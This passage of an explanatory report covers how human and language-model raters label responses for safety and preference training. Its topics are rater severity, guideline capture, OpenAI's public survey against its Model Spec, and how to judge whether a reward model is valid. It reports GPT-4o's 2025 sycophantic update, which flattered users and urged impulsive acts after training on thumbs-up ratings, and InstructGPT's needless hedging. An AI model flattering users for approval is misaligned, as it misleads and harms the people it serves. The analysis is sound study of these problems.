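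A model proposed by Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, helps explain when severity is an error. They use "severity" to mean how serious a safety violation is, which is called seriousness here to avoid confusion. Each response i has an underlying seriousness, V_i, and rater j perceives it as

$$V_i^j = f_j(V_i).$$

The function f_j comes from the guidelines if the rater is trained to follow them, and from personal experience if the rater is a member of the public. Unlike the Rasch model, this model does not assume that all raters share one scale, so one person can give a response a 2 and another can give it a 4 without either making a mistake.

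Raters can still be poor judges under this model. A response that a good rater scores higher should be more likely to be a violation, and the rater's scores should separate violations from safe responses. Testing this requires a reference for what counts as a violation. Mishra and colleagues use either the verdicts of trained raters following guidelines or the judgment of the wider crowd, excluding the rater being tested.

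Whether raters look good can depend on the standard they are compared with. An earlier version of one paper compared demographic groups' ratings of AI-generated images with experts' verdicts. Higher scores from the Latinx and East Asian groups were the least predictive of experts calling an image unsafe. Those groups may have used the scale differently, or they may have seen harms that the experts missed. A comparison with experts alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

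A company can therefore choose its rule by asking whom the labels should represent.

| Labels should represent | How to treat severity | Good reason to remove a rater |
|---|---|---|
| The company's policy | As an error; adjust to the guideline author's reference scores | Still misapplies the guidelines after training |
| A fact, such as a legal deadline | As an error; adjust to verified answers | Keeps getting facts wrong |
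| Users' own views | As information, unless it is only a habit with numbers | Answers at random or dishonestly, but not for disagreeing |

If a panel has authority over the decision, the company should not adjust its members' votes at all.

A rater who habitually gives low scores can look the same as one who has a stricter view of harm. Omar and Ines might want the chatbot to refuse the same requests, even though Omar writes 3 where Ines writes 5. Asking them both "Should the chatbot refuse this?" would show whether they disagree about what it should do. If Omar also scores recipes two points low, he probably just gives low scores. If he is strict only about medical advice and repeats those judgments weeks later, he more likely has a considered view about harm.

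Correcting severe raters can misrepresent users when the severity reflects a real difference in what people find harmful. Suppose people who have experienced online abuse rate a response 62 out of 100 for harm, and everyone else rates it 48. The first group makes up 30% of users but only 10% of raters. The average is 52.2 among users and 49.4 among raters, so a company that blocks responses above 50 would wrongly allow this one. Adjusting every rater to the pool's average would keep the score at 49.4. The company should instead leave the ratings unadjusted and weight each group by its share of users.

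### Language models as raters

A language model can score thousands of responses against the guidelines without tiring, and rescoring them costs little. But research from 2026 shows that language models, like human raters, differ in severity and exhibit other rater effects.

Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models answer the ten questions from the hate speech project described earlier, then placed the models on the scale set by human raters. All nine flagged hateful content more readily than the median human rater, which counts as low severity on that project's scale. In a larger set of 33 models, more capable models tended to flag less, with a correlation of 0.52 between severity and general capability.

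Models that rank work similarly can still differ widely in severity. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1,000. Each model's scores correlated with the human scores at between .47 and .56. Yet the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest averaged 189 points below. A company that chose a model by its correlation would have missed this 219-point difference.

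Trained people can agree much more closely than models on how high scores should be overall. On four sets of English essays, the average scores of two human raters differed by about 1% of the scale, while those of the most lenient and harshest of 11 models differed by 15 to 33%. This exaggerates the contrast, since the extremes of 11 models will usually be further apart than two people. After allowing for this, Sunkavalli still found that severity varied 8 to 15 times as much among models as among people.

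Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human scores to estimate how far each model's scores differed from people's on average, then corrected for that difference. The typical error on other essays fell from 191 points to 160. Most of the error remained because the models and people disagreed about which essays were better, which adjusting the average can't fix. Averaging several scores from the same model for each essay made its scores more stable but did not make them accurate.

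High agreement between models can also hide problems with the rating scale. Sachdeva and Boudol found that the thresholds between the models' answers were out of order for the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide. Yet the models agreed closely on the violence question (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758) because they misused the scale in similar ways. Human raters had also struggled with five options for the genocide question, so a company should check the scale whether people or models use it.

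Model ratings can depend on details that should not matter. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, four of the nine models became significantly less likely to give hateful ratings. For one of them, GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the next higher answer fell by almost half. All nine also had a lower threshold for comments about Muslims than the human scale predicted.

The evidence on halo is less clear. Sunkavalli's planned comparison was between the models' halo on Brazilian essays and human raters' halo on English essays, and the models appeared to be worse. When models and people scored the same English essays on the same criteria, no model showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters. This later check was not part of the original plan, so the question remains open. Asking a model about each criterion in a separate request is a simple precaution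 that roughly halved its halo.

A new version of a model can behave like a new rater. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that severity changed in every pair, but not in a consistent direction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. These exact differences will not apply to later models, but a company can measure the change by having the old and new versions score the same anchor items. Twenty essays were usually enough to detect four of the five changes, while the smallest, 19 points, needed about 100.

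Language models may be better suited to some rating tasks than others. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) compared 17 small open-weight models with eight human raters on 1,600 news summaries. They fitted a Rasch model to each group and called a judgment hard if the ratings were far from the Rasch model's predictions. For consistency with the source article, 74.7% of judgments were hard for language models and 50.8% for people. For coherence, 34.8% were hard for language models and 57.3% for people.

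Cong and colleagues suggest sending people the cases that are likely to be hard for models but easy for humans. This seems better than replacing every rater with a model, although which cases these are will change as models improve, and the largest model in the study had only 14 billion parameters. "Hard" also means that the ratings were difficult to predict, not necessarily that they were wrong.

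### What replacement does to guideline capture

Replacing raters with a language model will usually make guideline capture stronger. Human raters use some of their own judgment, even when the company tells them not to. Suppose the guidelines favor sending tenants to a lawyer, and 80% of raters comply while 20% choose the letter anyway. The best-fitting reward is then about 1.4 points higher for the lawyer response than for the letter. If a language model follows the rule every time, the labels no longer limit that gap or contain any evidence that someone would prefer the letter.

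Replacing raters with a model is an improvement if the company wants its policy applied evenly. OpenAI's Model Spec Ranker, for example, ranks responses by how well they follow OpenAI's published Model Spec. But if the labels are supposed to represent users, the company has removed the people whose disagreement might have revealed a problem. Telling the model to judge as a user would does not solve this, because the company still needs real users to check the model's guesses.

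When the guidelines don't cover a case, the model's labels depend on its own training, which may include preference labels from an earlier group of raters. That training may also explain why the models have different thresholds for comments about different groups. The labels can then differ from users' judgment in ways that nobody at the company chose.

A language model does make the effect of individual rules easier to study. The company can delete the rule about lawyers, have the same model judge the same 1,000 pairs again and count how many labels change. It would also need to run the original guidelines twice to learn how many labels change by chance. This experiment is much harder with human raters, because people can't forget a rule on request. The experiment would show how much the rule affects the labels, but the company would still have to ask tenants whether they agree with the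 rule.

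## Checking trained raters against users

To find out whether tenants agree with the rule about lawyers, a company has to show them the same pairs of responses that its raters judged. If tenants and raters choose differently, it could be because the raters have studied the guidelines, come from a different population, or aren't waiting for a deposit themselves. Testing several groups can separate these causes.

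### Who should judge the same pairs

The company takes a random sample of real prompts, with the users' permission, and two responses to each. Four groups then choose between the responses:

- guideline authors
- trained raters doing their normal job
- untrained people from the same labor pool
- users judging responses to prompts they wrote themselves

Users should also judge some prompts that other users wrote. Without those judgments, the company could not tell whether untrained recruits judge differently from users because of who they are or because they did not write the prompts.

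| Groups compared | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|
| Trained raters and untrained recruits | Training |
| Untrained recruits and users judging other people's prompts | Who was recruited |
| Users judging other people's prompts and users judging their own | Not being the person who asked |
| Guideline authors and trained raters | How closely the raters reproduce the authors' standard |

As in the trial of training proposed earlier, the company has to choose at random which recruits to train, because its existing raters differ from newcomers in screening and experience as well as training. It should also skip its usual screening, because training will seem to change very little if every recruit has already passed a test of agreement with the guideline authors.

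Each prompt has only one author, so the company can't measure how often authors of the same prompt agree, but it can compare the author with other users. If two users who did not write the prompt agree with each other 70% of the time, but the author agrees with each of them only 60% of the time, the author probably knows or wants something that the others can't see. For example, a tenant may have already sent two letters without mentioning them in the prompt.

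A study can ask trained raters to judge a second batch by their own preferences instead of the guidelines. If their choices move back towards those of the untrained recruits, training changed their reported judgments more than their preferences.

### What an agreement rate of 62% means

In this invented example, several users and several trained raters judge every pair. Two users agree 70% of the time, two trained raters 85%, and a rater and a user 62%. To judge whether 62% is low, a company needs to know what the figure would be if the two groups had the same favorites.

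Let p be the share of a group that chooses the group's favorite response. Two members agree if both choose the favorite or both reject it, so their agreement rate is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

For users, a rate of 0.70 gives p = 0.816. For raters, a rate of 0.85 gives p = 0.918. If both groups have the same favorite, a rater and a user agree with probability

$$0.816 \times 0.918 + 0.184 \times 0.082 = 0.765.$$

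If they have opposite favorites, the probability is 1 − 0.765 = 0.235. Let f be the share of pairs on which the favorites are opposite. The observed rate is then a mixture of the two:

$$0.765\,(1-f) + 0.235\,f = 0.62, \qquad f = \frac{0.765-0.62}{0.765-0.235} \approx 0.27.$$

Raters and users therefore have opposite majorities on about 27% of the pairs.

This calculation assumes that everyone must pick a response, that people choose independently, and that each group is as united on one pair as on any other. The last assumption is unrealistic, because people nearly always agree about some pairs and split over others. Without it, 76.5% is still the highest rate the two groups could reach, so 62% still shows that they differ. But they could differ without their majorities preferring opposite responses.

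Suppose raters are unanimous on 70 of 100 pairs and evenly split on 30, while users are unanimous on 40 and evenly split on 60. Two raters would again agree 85% of the time and two users 70%. If both groups are unanimous on the same 24 pairs, with the same favorites, a rater and a user always agree on those pairs and agree half the time on the other 76, for an overall rate of 62%. No pair has opposite majorities, and the groups differ only in which pairs they find hard to decide. The company therefore needs to look at the votes on each pair as well as the overall rates.

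Comparing the trained raters with the untrained recruits shows how much of the gap comes from training. Suppose the recruits agree with each other 70% of the time and with users 68% of the time. The same calculation gives opposite majorities on only 5% of pairs, so training accounts for most of the 27%. The drop in agreement with users, from 68% to 62%, understates this effect because training also made the raters agree with each other more. That should have raised their agreement with users if the majority had still preferred the same responses.

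A small test gives only a rough answer. With 400 pairs, each judged by one rater and one user, the margin of error on the 62% is about five points. This leads to a margin of about nine points on the 27%, even if the other two rates are exact.

People's inconsistency also limits how well anyone can match them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 68% of their choices, which is the rate expected if each person picked a usual favorite 80% of the time. A rater who always guessed the favorite would then match only 80% of their choices.

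### OpenAI's survey of the public

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports the largest published comparison between a company's rules and the public's preferences. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All could read English, but they were allowed to explain their choices in their native language.

Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, which OpenAI had written to raise questions of values, and ranked four responses to each. Three represented different opinions about the best answer, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. OpenAI then gave its Model Spec to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same responses. OpenAI calls this setup the Model Spec Ranker.

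On average, people agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

This survey does not include all the groups needed to detect guideline capture among raters. The ranker stands in for the guideline authors, and the participants are close to the untrained group, but there were no trained raters. Because the prompts were synthetic, no participant judged an answer to their own question.

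OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes to the Model Spec. In one method, a reasoning model suggested new wording and kept the versions that made the ranker agree more with the participants. In another, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. The researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed.

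OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary, gives the wording of one change that OpenAI adopted. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content". The new text allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic, politician or party. Both versions prohibit manipulating an individual or demographic group by exploiting their characteristics.

OpenAI did not adopt two other proposals. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that many participants wanted more tailored political content, which OpenAI rejected because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Participants also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but postponed the change for more research and product work. OpenAI's current *Political campaigning restrictions* still prohibit individualized or segmented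 campaign messages, even if a person reviews them before sending.

In Coyne's terms, participants supplied evidence but had no authority. OpenAI also did not ask them whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

### Why 80% needs a baseline

An 80% match could mean that the Model Spec fits the public almost perfectly or that it contradicts the majority on many questions. Which is true depends on how often participants agreed with each other, and OpenAI's announcement does not give that figure. The table assumes that the 80% counts choices between two responses, and otherwise uses the same assumptions as the worked example.

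| Two participants agree | Best match any ranker could reach | What an 80% match would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 68% of the time | 80% | The ranker always picks the majority's favorite |
| 80% of the time | 89% | It opposes the majority on 11% of pairs |
| 90% of the time | 95% | It opposes the majority on 16% of pairs |

OpenAI released the participants' data, so outside researchers can calculate the missing rate.

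Researchers also have to compare agreement rates that were measured the same way, because people usually agree more often with a majority than with another person, even when their judgment is no better. For *Apertus* (2025), an open language model, the people who checked one part of the training data agreed with each other 66% of the time and with the majority 83% of the time.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) confuses how often experts agree with each other with how often a model can agree with them. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper treats this as a practical upper limit for a model trained on their labels. But a model that always chose the experts' favorite could match individual experts up to 83% of the time. Two experts agree less often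 than that because both sometimes depart from the favorite.

An average can also hide a serious conflict on one topic. If the ranker matched people 83% of the time on nine-tenths of the prompts and 53% on the rest, the average would still be 80%. The average also depends on which prompts OpenAI chose, and a survey with more questions about sex and politics would probably have produced a lower figure.

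### Why the ranker is not a neutral reading of the Spec

For some prompts, the Model Spec allows more than one ranking. As an example, OpenAI cites the rule that the model should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, which readers could apply in many ways. OpenAI therefore expects the results to depend on which model does the ranking.

OpenAI also acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how its ranker interprets the Spec, which could make the Spec look closer to public opinion than it is. When a rule is vague, the ranker may rank responses by what people tend to like, and its choice then counts as agreement between the public and the Spec. OpenAI could check this by having the same model rank the responses without seeing the Spec. If agreement hardly fell, the 80% figure would be weak evidence that the rules themselves match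 public opinion.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the full OpenAI Model Spec and had each model judge whether responses complied, broke the rules or were ambiguous. Any two of the models agreed only about 70% of the time, largely because they interpreted the principles and their wording differently.

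The choice of judge made a large difference to the results. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for scenarios in which all five of the OpenAI models they tested gave a problematic response. These made up 9.7% of the scenarios where those models differed most if a majority of the three judges had to object, and 49.4% if one objection was enough. They had designed the scenarios to force a choice between two values, so ordinary requests should cause fewer disputes.

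Model judges also differ in severity. *SpecEval* (2025) tested judges on specifications from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and found that GPT-4.1 was the strictest and Gemini 2.0 Flash the most permissive. When one judge ranks all the responses, its severity does not change their order, so severity should not affect OpenAI's ranker. Different interpretations of a rule can still change the order.

The people who wrote the Spec could explain what they meant by it, and OpenAI had access to their interpretation during its internal review. They could not rank hundreds of thousands of responses, but they could rank a random sample of a few hundred, which OpenAI could use to estimate how often the ranker departs from their interpretation.

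### What CoVal adds

Rankings show that participants disagreed with the Spec but not why. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) looked for the reasons in another part of the same survey. After ranking the responses, participants rated six possible criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and they could also write their own. On a question about universal basic income, some people wanted arguments on both sides, while others wanted the model to take a clear position.

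After removing unusable entries, the researchers had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. They released two versions:

- CoVal-full keeps the conflicting criteria, with an average of 15.4 per prompt.
- CoVal-core keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that are compatible with each other.

CoVal-core is easier to use, but it often reflects the dominant views in the group. If most tenants want a letter and a minority want a referral to a lawyer, CoVal-core may omit the minority's criterion.

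To score a response with CoVal-full, a program adds up points for the criteria that the response satisfies. Each criterion is worth its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. An average rating of 8 is therefore worth 16 points if 16 people rated the criterion, but only 8 points if one person did. The program divides the total by the highest possible score. For CoVal-core, the score is the share of criteria that the response satisfies.

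Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on new responses to 140 of the prompts. They recruited 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part in the original survey. When two responses had different scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings into one order per prompt, CoVal-full agreed with 75% of the comparisons in that order and CoVal-core with 76%.

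Both sets of figures describe the same scores. If 60% of people prefer A to B, a score that puts A first matches their combined ranking but agrees with only 60% of them individually. A company that reports "75% agreement with users" should therefore say whether it means individual users or their combined ranking.

The match with the combined ranking was lower on the original responses, at 61% for CoVal-full and 58% for CoVal-core. This is surprising because the same participants had just read those responses when they rated the criteria. Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing the two studies because the sets of responses differed. In the later study, people ranked only three responses to each prompt, one of which a language model had rewritten to satisfy more of the criteria.

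A company investigating guideline capture may find the criteria more useful than the scores. If tenants write "include a letter I can send" and the guidelines include "refer legal questions to a professional", the company can see which rule to reconsider. However, the criteria are incomplete, and the six that participants saw first may have influenced what they wrote.

### Comparisons between trained people and others

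No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate how training affects preference raters by comparing trained raters with users on the same pairs. In the closest studies, people label emotions, empathy or the content of texts, and each study lacks at least one of the groups needed for this comparison.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares crowd workers with trained experts, using four sets of conversations and 21 measures of empathy. Agreement was low, with a median weighted kappa of 0.33, and the crowd gave higher average scores on 18 of the 21 measures. The experts differed from the crowd in background as well as training, so the study can't show which caused the gap. It also takes the experts' judgment as the standard, though a person who wanted comfort might have sided with the crowd.

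A similar gap appears when people classify political and social texts using a codebook. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowd workers in the United States agreed with a study's human coders less often than those coders agreed with each other. The crowd workers also disagreed more among themselves on ambiguous texts. Again, the two groups differed in both recruitment and training.

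*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) provides the best evidence on how well raters can judge on someone else's behalf. Writers labelled the emotions they had meant to express in their posts, and other people then labelled the same posts. Kappa between writers and readers ranged from 0 to 0.45. A rater who has to guess what a user wants faces a similar problem, although choosing a response is a different task from labelling an emotion.

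Companies could avoid the guesswork by collecting labels directly from users, as ChatGPT does when it shows someone two answers and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, argue that users are the best judges of answers to their own prompts but have no obligation to choose carefully. The usual checks don't work, because a company can't prepare gold answers for prompts it has never seen or make users repeat their choices.

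Cai and Li propose taking the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. An attentive user should choose the stronger model more often, while a careless one will choose each about half the time. In their model, the probability that user j chooses the stronger model is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta_j\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

where μ is how often the stronger model gives the better answer and η (eta) is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.7, a user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time has an attentiveness of 0.5. One who chooses it 50% of the time has an attentiveness of 0, and the company would discard that user's labels.

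This filter can reintroduce the standard that the company was trying to check. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ from a few dozen pairs labelled by engineers or language experts. If those experts prefer the stronger model's referrals to lawyers, a tenant who carefully chooses the weaker model's letters will look inattentive, just as Lena's labels looked like guesses under Crowd-BT. The company can use the filter on tasks where users and experts share a standard, but should not use it to test whether they do.

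### When users approved of the wrong model

Even a perfectly run test would only show where raters and users differ. A guideline author could reply that the users are wrong, and OpenAI's experience in April 2025 supports that reply.

On April 25, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

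Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who were experienced model designers and knew the Model Spec well, said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. In this case, the people closest to the guideline authors' standard had noticed something that didn't show up in users' ratings. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users and later described that decision as "the wrong call". It began withdrawing the update three days after the release.

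This was not a controlled test of user feedback, because OpenAI had combined several changes, including some to the model's memory. OpenAI also described its explanation as an early assessment. Its release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, so better testing might have caught the problem without any change in how OpenAI used ratings. User feedback after the release also helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw the update.

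The episode shows that immediate approval is a poor standard on its own. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This does not justify overruling users whenever they disagree with guideline writers. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, as OpenAI says, and a company that ignored ratings would miss many real mistakes.

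### Clicks, considered views and consequences

"What users want" can mean what they click, what they endorse after thinking about it, or what turns out to be good for them. A company should record these separately, because a response can do well on one and badly on another.

| Standard | How to measure it | Landlord example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users click | Ratings or choices made at the time | The tenant likes the confident letter | Rewards flattery and first impressions |
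| What users endorse on reflection | Choices after they consider the reasons for each response | The tenant still wants a letter, but with the deadline checked | Whoever presents the reasons can steer the choice |
| What is good for users or others | Later outcomes and expert checks | The landlord returns the deposit | Slow to measure, and someone must decide what counts as good |

Votes and other public signals reflect preference even less directly than private clicks do. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, studied 1.17 million answers on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. Vote counts depend partly on how many people see a question and when, so they compared answers only with others to the same question. They still treated votes as a sign of engagement, not a direct measure of what people prefer. Answers with more votes tended to be more emotional and memorable, while explicit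 reasoning had a weak negative association with votes. A model trained on such votes might write an emotional letter to a landlord that contains no legal argument.

Measuring considered views takes more work. In *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues argue that what a value means to someone depends on their situation and can change over time, which is a reason to ask the tenant instead of a rater. They also argue that people often need guided reflection or discussion to become aware of their values, so the tenant's first answer may not be enough.

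*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) describes one way to do this. Five computer science students each ranked four CoVal responses to a contested request while thinking aloud. They then described an ideal answer and the factors it should get right. After a structured exercise, they described both again, and the researcher asked whether and how their views had changed. Each session took 60 to 90 minutes, so a company could use this method on a small sample of disputed pairs but not on a whole dataset.

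A response can affect people who never see the conversation. A campaign worker might want a different message for every voter, even after careful thought, and the messages might help the campaign. OpenAI objected to tailored political content because of its effect on everyone else. Participants had ranked responses to one prompt at a time, so their rankings could not measure the effect of thousands of campaigns doing the same thing. Such wider effects are a legitimate reason to depart from users' preferences, but a company could also use them to excuse any rule it likes. It should write down whom the rule protects and what evidence would change its mind.

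The company can apply these distinctions to the pairs where trained raters and users disagree. Suppose most raters and most users really do prefer opposite responses on 27 of the 100 pairs in the worked example. After considering the reasons for both responses, users switch to the raters' choice on 12 pairs and keep their own on 15. A lawyer then finds a serious legal error in the response users prefer on four of the 15. On these four pairs and the 12 where users switched, the guidelines may serve users better than their own first choices.

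That leaves 11 pairs on which users have thought about their choice and the lawyer has found no serious error. Unless the company can show that the users' favorites would harm someone else, these pairs are the strongest candidates for guideline capture. The company should find out which rules the raters were following and ask the guideline writers to justify or change them.

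## Judging whether a reward model trained on the labels is valid

A company that has trained a reward model on its raters' labels usually checks how often the model picks the same response as a rater. Agreement can be high even if the model is a poor guide to what tenants want, because this check tests only one of several claims the company relies on.

### The claims behind a reward

The psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from test scores, not of the test itself. Michael Kane, a researcher in educational testing, turned this idea into a method. The tester writes down what the scores should mean, lists each step of reasoning from the raw answers to that meaning, and collects evidence for every step. If one necessary step fails, the whole argument fails, however strong the evidence for the other steps.

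Sachdeva and Boudol likewise begin by stating the property they want to measure. It may be true of a reward model that "a higher reward means that the response follows our policy on legal advice" but not that "a higher reward means that tenants find the response more helpful", or the reverse. A company that wants to make the statement about tenants has to support five claims.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What can break it |
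|---|---|---|
| Ratings reflect the guidelines | Gold answers, repeated items, severity estimates | Severity, centrality, drift |
| The guidelines reflect the intended standard | Users' choices on the same pairs | Guideline capture |
| The reward model reproduces the ratings | Accuracy and calibration on held-out labels | Noisy or contradictory labels |
| Its scores hold on new prompts | Labels on prompts from new users, topics and dates | Cues that worked only in the training data |
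| Its scores hold under optimization | People's judgments of the trained language model's responses | Small biases that training magnifies |

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on labels held out of training, its calibration, and the behavior of the language model trained with it. A reward model is calibrated if, for example, raters choose a response 73% of the time when the model gives it a 73% chance of being chosen.

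A public benchmark can't replace this evidence. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that many judgments, such as which requests a chatbot should refuse, depend on one organization's policies. If a company wants its chatbot to refer tenants to lawyers, its reward model should score badly on a benchmark built from the choices of people who prefer that the chatbot draft letters.

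### How rater effects reach the reward model

Severity cancels when one rater judges both responses, so it causes the most trouble when a company builds pairs from different raters' scores. In the earlier example, when Omar scored the better response, A, and Ines scored B, A won 40% of the time instead of 73%. If the company assigns responses at random, Ines scores A and Omar scores B in the other half of their pairs. A wins 92% of those, so it wins 66% overall. The best-fitting reward still puts A ahead, but by 0.66 points instead of 1. Random assignment makes the severity difference act as noise, and with enough labels the reward model can still learn the right order.

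Differences in severity do more damage when each rater scores a different model's responses. If Omar, the stricter rater, scores all the responses from the company's new language model and Ines scores all those from the old one, the new model's better response wins only 40% of the time. Collecting more labels this way increases the reward model's confidence in the wrong order. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns of the same error on leaderboards, where a language model with a lenient judge can outrank one with a strict judge.

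The reward model receives no information about which model wrote a response, but it can learn stylistic features. If the new model writes in short paragraphs, training may lower the reward for short paragraphs on all prompts. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes this risk for any feature common among preferred responses, such as a polite tone, which can raise the reward even on prompts where it is irrelevant.

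Severity towards one topic can distort the ranking of responses when only some of them mention that topic. Suppose Omar is strict only about legal answers, and the company trains its reward model directly on scores. If every response to a prompt is about law, they all lose the same amount of reward and their order stays the same. But if a tenant asks how to prepare for moving out and only one of two responses mentions the law on deposits, that response loses points for its topic, and the language model may learn to leave legal information out.

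When raters' standards drift, the training labels mix standards from different periods. Suppose 80% of raters chose a page about lawyers in January, but only 40% choose it after a ruling in March. If each period supplies half the labels, the reward model learns a 60% preference for the page, which is the wrong response by the current standard. A random sample of held-out labels contains the same mixture, so overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. Splitting the sample by date would show that the model matches 80% of the January labels but only 40% of the recent ones.

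A pool can also contain two standards at once. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) cites an experiment with a rater who liked short and long texts but not medium ones. A model trained on that rater's preferences behaved very differently from one trained on two raters, one who liked short texts and one who liked long ones.

### Why held-out accuracy misses guideline capture

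In the earlier example, raters and users had opposite favorites on about 27% of pairs. An individual rater chose the raters' favorite 92% of the time, and an individual user chose the users' favorite 82% of the time. Suppose a reward model learns the raters' standard perfectly and always picks their favorite. It will match 92% of held-out rater labels. Its agreement with users, using the unrounded 27.4%, is

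$$(1-0.274)\times 0.816 + 0.274 \times 0.184 \approx 0.64.$$

A reward model that always picked the users' favorite would match users 82% of the time, but it would do much worse on the company's usual test.

| Reward model | Agreement with a rater | Agreement with a user |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the raters' favorite | 92% | 64% |
| Always picks the users' favorite | 69% | 82% |

A company that selects models by their accuracy on held-out rater labels would therefore keep the model that is worse for users. Held-out accuracy is the probability that the model's choice matches a rater's, so it would still be 92% if every user's preferences changed. Checking calibration doesn't help either, because a model that gives the raters' favorite a 92% chance is perfectly calibrated for raters, even on the pairs where only 18% of users agree.

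The gap is smaller if raters and users differ only in which pairs they find hard to decide. In the earlier example, a model that had learned the raters' preferences would match raters 85% of the time and users 62%, while the best possible match with users was 70%. The model falls short of 70% because users are unanimous but raters are evenly split on 16 of the 100 pairs, so the raters' labels on those pairs don't indicate which response users prefer.

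Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI suspected that one of their own instructions had affected InstructGPT in this way. They had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", meaning honesty about uncertainty, and the finished model hedged even when the answer was fairly clear. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there were too many unpredictable factors to know. The researchers thought the reward model had learned to favor hedging from the raters, but they did not test this. If they were right, a test against held-out labels from the same raters would have scored the hedging as a success.

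### InstructGPT's cross-validation

The same 2022 paper includes a test that may look like a solution. OpenAI divided its raters into five groups, trained a reward model on the labels of four groups and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this with each group left out in turn. The reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by raters whose labels they had trained on and 69.6% of choices by raters in the group left out. (Gehrmann writes that the paper contains no evaluation of the reward model, which overlooks this test.)

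The small drop is good evidence that the reward models had learned more than the habits of particular raters. It is weak evidence about what users want, because all five groups worked under the same instructions and could take hard cases to the same researchers. If those instructions had moved every rater away from what users wanted, a model trained on four groups would still have predicted the fifth well, scoring 92% in the 27% example.

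The accuracy could have been higher. Pairs of OpenAI's raters agreed 72.6% of the time, so by the method used earlier, a model that always picked the response most raters preferred could have matched about 84% of their choices.

OpenAI had better evidence for other claims. It tested whether the results hold on new prompts by evaluating the finished model on prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. A separate group of unscreened raters also preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the training raters did, so the result did not depend on screening. But these raters were judging responses to other people's prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a user may have meant something different from what a rater inferred. To test whether the results hold for users, a company would have to replace the fifth group with the people who wrote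 the prompts.

### What reward models learn from their labels

An audit can compare a reward model with the labels it was trained on. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) did this with 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data. It used two reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant, one trained with Anthropic's data and one without it.

Training on the data raised the reward model's agreement with the human labels from 57% to 74%. The model newly matched 26% of the labels but stopped matching 8%. After training, it disagreed with 26% of the labels, which Revel and colleagues call "alignment resistance".

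The 74% result is probably better than that name suggests. When raters disagree, a reward model cannot match every label unless it memorizes them. Anthropic's workers agreed with its researchers about 63% of the time. If two workers agreed with each other about as often, a model that always picked the response most workers preferred would match roughly 75% of their labels, so 74% would be close to the limit.

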